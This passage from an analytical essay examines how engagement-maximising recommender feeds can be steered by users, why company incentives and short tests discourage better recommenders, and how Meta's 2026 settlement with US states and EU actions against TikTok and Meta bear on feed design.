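(The paper discounts later rewards gradually instead of using a fixed cut-off, but reaches the same formula.) Users who look further ahead than this can train the algorithm to serve them. Others accept what it offers, and it keeps recommending what holds their attention, in effect training them.

The rule applies when other people's behaviour makes the tempting item the algorithm's usual choice. If enough users share someone's taste and would refuse the tempting item, the algorithm offers the preferred one from the start. People who have unusual tastes, or who want something different from what most users want at that moment, therefore do most of the work.

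### How much a button helps

The paper then adds a small button that lets users signal their lack of interest at a slight inconvenience, such as an extra click. Users can then reveal what they want without refusing every tempting item. In the table, the preferred item is worth 5 and holds attention for four minutes, the tempting item holds it for ten, and each click lowers the value to the user by 0.1.

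| Value of the tempting item | Critical horizon without a button | Critical horizon with a button |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 6.6 |

Users have to look furthest ahead when the tempting item is nearly as good as the preferred one, because there is less to gain from each later recommendation. The hardest feeds to correct are therefore those in which every item is almost good enough, rather than the worst feeds. No single item seems worth refusing, even though the losses add up over hundreds of items.

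The formula also shows that a button helps least against the most compelling content. If the tempting item in the second row kept people's attention for 40 minutes rather than ten, the critical horizon with a button would be 4.7, hardly better than 5 without one. In the model, the button works only for people who also refuse many of the tempting items, and the longer an item keeps their attention, the more often they have to refuse it. An engagement-maximizing system gains little by changing its recommendations for someone who clicks "not interested" but keeps watching similar videos.

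All of this is theoretical. The model assumes that users know exactly how much they value each item and that the algorithm has complete information about their strategy. Real users have to guess whether skipping a video or tapping on one has any effect, so steering is probably harder than the model suggests. The model also leaves out creators, who might respond to successful steering by making new kinds of tempting content.

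### Whose job it should be

The model gives a reason to doubt that platforms can leave this work to users, because people who plan ahead get a better feed, while people who act on impulse get one that encourages them to continue. The second group probably includes many of the people who are unhappiest with their own scrolling. To fix their feeds, they would need persistent self-control, which they already have trouble with.

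Sliders and written requests demand much less of users if the platform treats them as instructions rather than as more evidence of what will hold their attention. A user could then decide once, in a calm moment, and the decision would still apply late at night without the user having to skip anything. It therefore matters whether platforms have to obey their own controls. The Knight-Georgetown Institute would require them to honour people's preferences about what to recommend and what to block.

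Even then, many people will never change a setting, and they shouldn't need to understand ranking to get a decent feed. The institute's proposed default for minors would help those who never touch the controls. A platform that doesn't know enough about what benefits minors in the long run would have to give them a recommender without personalisation. Under the institute's proposals for the United States, adults who ignore the controls would still get whatever the platform had chosen for them. Likewise, MySky users who never open the settings panel read a feed that its developers have balanced.

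## Whether companies have reason to build better recommenders

Most people keep the feed a company gives them, so it matters whether the company gains anything by making that feed better. Many critics think it doesn't. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A platform earns more when people spend more time on it.
2. Time spent is a poor guide to endorsed value, the user's own judgement on reflection.
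3. Companies release the changes that raise measured revenue.
4. So companies don't release recommenders that would serve users better.

The conclusion is too broad even if all three premises are true. A company that cared only about revenue would still release a change that raised both revenue and endorsed value. The argument applies only to changes that help users but cost the company money, so its importance depends on how common those changes are.

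### Do the premises hold?

For platforms that sell advertising, the first premise is roughly right. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says that investors reward companies for delivering large audiences to advertisers, and that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use. In *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, Griffith imagines a platform whose recommender leaves people happier and better informed, so that time spent, ads seen and revenue all fall by 30%. But revenue doesn't follow time exactly. A real platform might recover some of the loss by charging more for ads that get more attention. When LinkedIn began using a language model to find posts, its revenue rose by 0.8%, while the number of members interacting daily rose by only 0.2%.

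Griffith, a software engineer, once built a recommender for a job site. Employers paid for the listings, and the best recommendation was one after which the user never needed the site again. Because employers and job seekers both wanted good matches, a simple form of collaborative filtering worked well. But the recommendations page earned nothing, and for a while it drew so many people away from the search page, which did earn money, that the company lost thousands of dollars a day.

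Companies' own data support the second premise, at least in part. Cunningham and colleagues report that many participants in the 2024 workshop had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to score lower on quality. Some said the pattern was stronger for political and health content. Companies usually assign quality scores without asking the viewer, so the scores don't measure endorsed value. But when Facebook asked users in 2020, it found something similar. Users were less likely to call its most widely seen posts good for the world, and more likely to call them bad, than posts in general.

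Participants also found that actions requiring some effort, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tended to matter more for retention than quick ones. A company that wants people to come back therefore has some reason to discount impulsive clicks.

The third premise is too strong. Most large platforms give substantial weight to quality scores, which lowers engagement somewhat, at least in the short run. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, and two other platforms at the workshop had special rules for ranking political and health content. Companies can have reasons for this besides retention, such as satisfying advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press. A more accurate premise is that companies usually release changes that raise use during a test of a week or two.

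### Changes that pay at once, later or never

Some changes help users and immediately increase use, so companies have every reason to release them once they find them. Meta's survey-trained interest model for Reels, which improved both ratings and engagement, seems to be one. Such examples were hard to find when Cunningham and colleagues published their paper in February 2024. Several platforms had told the researchers that predicted survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but the researchers knew of no clear public evidence of this.

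Other changes reduce use at first but increase it later. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in its value formula, which mainly meant weaker penalties for clickbait and for sites that exist to show ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. A one-month test would have made the quality terms look harmful to Facebook.

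YouTube had a similar experience in 2012, when it began to optimise for watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Watch time is still a form of engagement, and critics now object to it much as they once objected to clicks. A change can benefit the company and still leave its recommender far from maximising endorsed value.

Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. It isn't clear that those users were better off, so this shows only that lost engagement doesn't always recover with time.

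Limits on teenagers' use are a better example of a change that might help users without ever making the company money. A daily limit reduces heavy use by design, and even a long experiment is unlikely to show that it increases viewing. Meta agreed to a daily limit in August 2026, in the second week of a trial.

Hidden like counts may be another example. An internal Instagram study found that hiding them reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. According to a 2021 Meta document that Massachusetts quoted in a lawsuit, only 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to opt in, while almost 50 times that share, 35%, left them hidden when that was the default. But these figures don't show how hiding likes affected use, and Meta could fairly point out that 65% of people turned the counts back on.

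### Why short tests miss delayed benefits

An invented example shows how a test can mislead an honest team. Suppose a platform loses 0.20% of its users each week. Engineers try three changes and compare total use with the old feed:

| Change | After 2 weeks | After 12 weeks | After 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user spends 0.2% more time | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% |
| Each user spends 1% less time, but only 0.15% leave each week | −0.9% | −0.4% | +1.6% |
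| Each user spends 1% less time, and 0.20% still leave each week | −1.0% | −1.0% | −1.0% |

The change that keeps more people is by far the best of the three after a year, but after two weeks it looks almost the same as the one that never produces a gain, and random variation could easily hide the difference. A team deciding at two weeks would release the 0.2% improvement and drop the other two.

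The better change doesn't overtake the old feed until week 20 and takes about 40 weeks to make up all the lost use. A team that releases this change halfway through a six-month review period will have a loss to report at the end.

Longer tests would solve this, but they are expensive and slow. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that a team has to wait a year to find out what keeps people on a platform for a year, and that it is risky to continue a test whose early results look bad. A cheaper solution would be a two-week measurement that reliably forecasts the result after a year. Meta's survey question about returning attempts this, though researchers have shown only that it helps predict who comes back the next day.

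### Dating apps and subscriptions

Dating apps are Griffith's clearest example of a conflict that better measurement can't fix. The ideal recommendation leads someone to a partner, and they delete the app. If a subscription costs $30 a month, an app that finds someone a partner in the first month earns $30, while one that keeps the same person hopeful for three years earns $1,080, or 36 times as much.

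A dating app that makes good matches might attract some new users through its reputation, since people who meet a partner tell their friends how. Griffith nevertheless thinks the whole industry has put revenue ahead of its users, more because of economics than malice. His account of the incentive is plausible, but he offers no data on whether any app shows people worse matches than it could.

People already pay for dating apps, so subscriptions don't automatically remove the conflict. A company that charges monthly earns more when users take longer to find a partner. Charging a fee when they find one would give the company a reason to shorten the search, but couples would then have a reason to hide their success. The job site avoided the problem because employers paid for what job seekers wanted.

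The conflict is milder for films and music, because a happy subscriber has no reason to leave. Netflix earns nothing from a third hour of viewing in an evening on an ad-free plan unless that hour makes the person more likely to keep paying. But people will keep paying for any service worth more to them than the fee, so subscriptions reward a company only for making its service good enough to keep. The company also still has a reason to cut costs, as Spotify did when it filled playlists with cheap background music.

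### Technical and commercial obstacles

The obstacles that Cunningham and colleagues describe are mostly technical. Survey answers are scarce, and several platforms found that the same prediction model worked better on some topics than on others, for example when comparing cats and politics. Broader measures of satisfaction barely move in most experiments. An internal Facebook document described measures of sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

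On most platforms, at most a few per cent of people use any user control other than following accounts, though one platform raised participation up to tenfold, partly by making controls easier to find. Some people also abuse controls, for example by reporting posts they want to suppress. Platforms have responded by limiting how much input from these controls counts, and some have considered scoring how trustworthy each user's reports are.

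The commercial obstacles include pressure for quarterly growth, rewards for short-term gains and the cost of long experiments. Griffith expects that if a better recommender reduced advertising revenue, someone would soon tell a product manager to "balance" it with engagement, and most of the benefit would disappear. Many of the workshop's 18 participants worked for platforms, and they may have found technical problems easier to discuss than their employers' finances.

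In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon ask why companies haven't already built recommenders that serve people's considered wishes, if users would value them. They consider three explanations: such recommenders may not be worth much money, they may be too difficult to build, or each company may be waiting for others to pay for research that would benefit all of them. They favour a combination of the last two. They expect companies to invest heavily once somebody shows that these recommenders are practical and profitable, but they see about a 30% chance that their model is badly wrong.

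Griffith disagrees because he thinks the main problem is economic and better technology won't solve it. Each view fits some of the evidence. Platforms did adopt predicted survey responses once these seemed to help retention, as Vendrov and Nixon would expect. But no research result will make a daily time limit profitable for a company that sells advertising. Someone outside the company has to change its incentives before it will make changes like that.

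### Making long-term effects public

The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants to change what companies measure and what the public can see. It proposes year-long experiments in which platforms would compare users who received the year's updates with users who didn't. They would count how many people in each group still used the platform daily after one, six and twelve months, survey both groups about their experiences, and track measures of harm and benefit. Platforms wouldn't have to disclose the changes they had made.

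This would expose updates that raise use for a month but drive people away within a year. The independent audit matters because a company could neglect the version without updates to make the new one look better. Changes that only prevent immediate harm, such as showing less content that encourages suicide, could go to both groups.

The experiment's main weakness is that it tests a year's changes together. A platform may make hundreds of changes in that time, so a few good ones could hide several bad ones. Companies would also choose how to measure long-term value, and the institute accepts that some may track daily use over time. A company could then present retention as evidence of value, though the required surveys would make that claim harder to sustain.

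The disclosure proposals are also less demanding than they sound. A platform would have to list every factor in its value formula, but would only have to say which quartile each factor's weight falls in. The institute reasons that raw weights are hard to interpret and that companies may call them trade secrets. Requiring companies to disclose how they judge their product teams seems more useful. If a team is judged only on engagement, outsiders would learn why its feed looks the way it does.

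Publicity can embarrass a company into running longer tests, but it doesn't make an unprofitable change profitable. The proposed default for minors goes further because it would apply regardless of its effect on revenue. The institute expects the fallback, a feed without personalisation, to give platforms a strong reason to find out what benefits young people, because personalisation is so valuable to them.

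The institute reserved its stricter proposals, such as published samples of widely seen posts, for countries outside the United States, where constitutional protection for companies' speech is less of an obstacle. It has since produced a toolkit of model provisions for lawmakers, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Modular Legislative Components to Help Spur Algorithmic Feeds that Put People First*.

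### Meta's settlement with US states

Lawsuits have already forced some changes. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google were negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and awarded $6 million. Scientific American (2026) reports that both companies have appealed. According to the privacy group EPIC, Meta lost a related case in New Mexico in August, with a judgment of nearly $1 billion.

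The larger case, which most US states had joined, went to trial on August 18. According to the California Attorney General's Office, the states alleged that Meta had built features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers and had misled the public about the risks. The states relied heavily on Meta's own research. On August 26, Meta announced a settlement with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia (terms in Meta, 2026). It took effect the next day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

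The main changes for users under 18 are:

- a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift
- a default block between midnight and 6 a.m.
- no push notifications during school hours, apart from messages and safety alerts
- a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use
- like counts hidden by default
- the option to turn off autoplay
- the option to make a feed without personalised recommendations the default

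Parents can require the last two. Private messages don't count towards the time limit. *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, says the protections will arrive over four to six months, so many teenagers may not have them until early 2027.

Most of these terms limit how long teenagers use the apps, and few affect how Meta ranks posts. A teenager who used to scroll for three hours will lose one, but the recommender can still fill the other two with whatever is hardest to stop watching. A more compelling feed earns Meta nothing extra from a teenager who has already reached the two-hour limit, but below that limit Meta's incentive is unchanged. The feed without personalised recommendations is optional, so most teenagers will probably never use it unless a parent steps in.

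Meta argues that restrictions on one app don't work because teenagers "simply move to another", so it wants YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same measures. Meta has an interest in saying this, but there is evidence that users do switch. When researchers gave Instagram users a chronological feed in 2020, the users spent some of the time they saved on TikTok and YouTube. If a teenager replaces an hour of Reels with an hour of TikTok, Meta loses revenue and the teenager may gain nothing.

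Competition can stop companies from adopting a limit they would all accept. Suppose two rival apps would each lose 5% of their teenage use if both adopted a time limit. If only one adopted it, that app would lose 10% and the other would gain 3%. Each app does better without the limit whatever its rival does, so neither will adopt it alone, even if both would accept a 5% loss to avoid years of lawsuits.

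The settlement is meant to solve this with money. Meta will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years, and another $5.3 billion if YouTube and TikTok introduce a one-hour limit, a night-time block and age checks, and make matching payments. If they join, Meta's limit will fall to one hour per app, its night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and both will last ten years instead of five. Meta's agreement to these terms suggests that it either cares a lot about its rivals joining or doubts that they will.

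Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, notes that rivals' participation would reduce any competitive disadvantage for Meta, and that some critics call the deal "regulatory capture via litigation". Others object that better age checks could threaten privacy, or that Meta is paying too little. Florida's attorney general, whose state isn't part of the deal, called it "peanuts". Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. The guaranteed payments are about 0.6% of that a year, but the limits on use could cost Meta more.

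An independent auditor will check compliance every year for five years. Meta will also share data from consenting users with a new research foundation, which could help outsiders find out whether the limits make teenagers better off or only move them to other apps.

### European action on recommender design

The European Union has challenged the recommenders themselves under its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the serious risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act against these platforms, issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design is addictive. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay and the highly personalised recommender (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). In July it made similar findings against Facebook and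 Instagram and told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU*).

On November 6, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* announced a preliminary finding about the "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed keeps recommending videos similar to those a person has already engaged with. The Commission is concerned about sequences of videos on sadness, isolation, mental health struggles or body image. It thinks TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough to reduce it.

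The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports several experiments that support the concern. Researchers set up accounts that posed as minors and engaged repeatedly with harmful content, and the platforms then recommended much more of it. These experiments show how a recommender responds to such behaviour, but not how many teenagers behave that way.

All the Commission's findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. If the November finding stands, TikTok will have to change how its recommender responds to vulnerable users, which a time limit alone wouldn't do. Other large platforms with similar feeds would also have reason to review theirs. In *Can EU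 Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) calls for binding design rules as well, so that reform doesn't depend on quick fixes after each case.

The possible fines are large enough to affect a company's decisions. The maximum is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which for Meta would be about $12 billion on its 2025 revenue. If a change to the feed permanently reduced that revenue by 1%, Meta would take six years to lose as much. If Meta thought the maximum fine was likely, making the change could be cheaper than risking the fine, even if the lost revenue never came back. If it thought the chance was only one in ten, the expected fine would be $1.2 billion, or about seven months of the lost revenue, and it might risk the fine.
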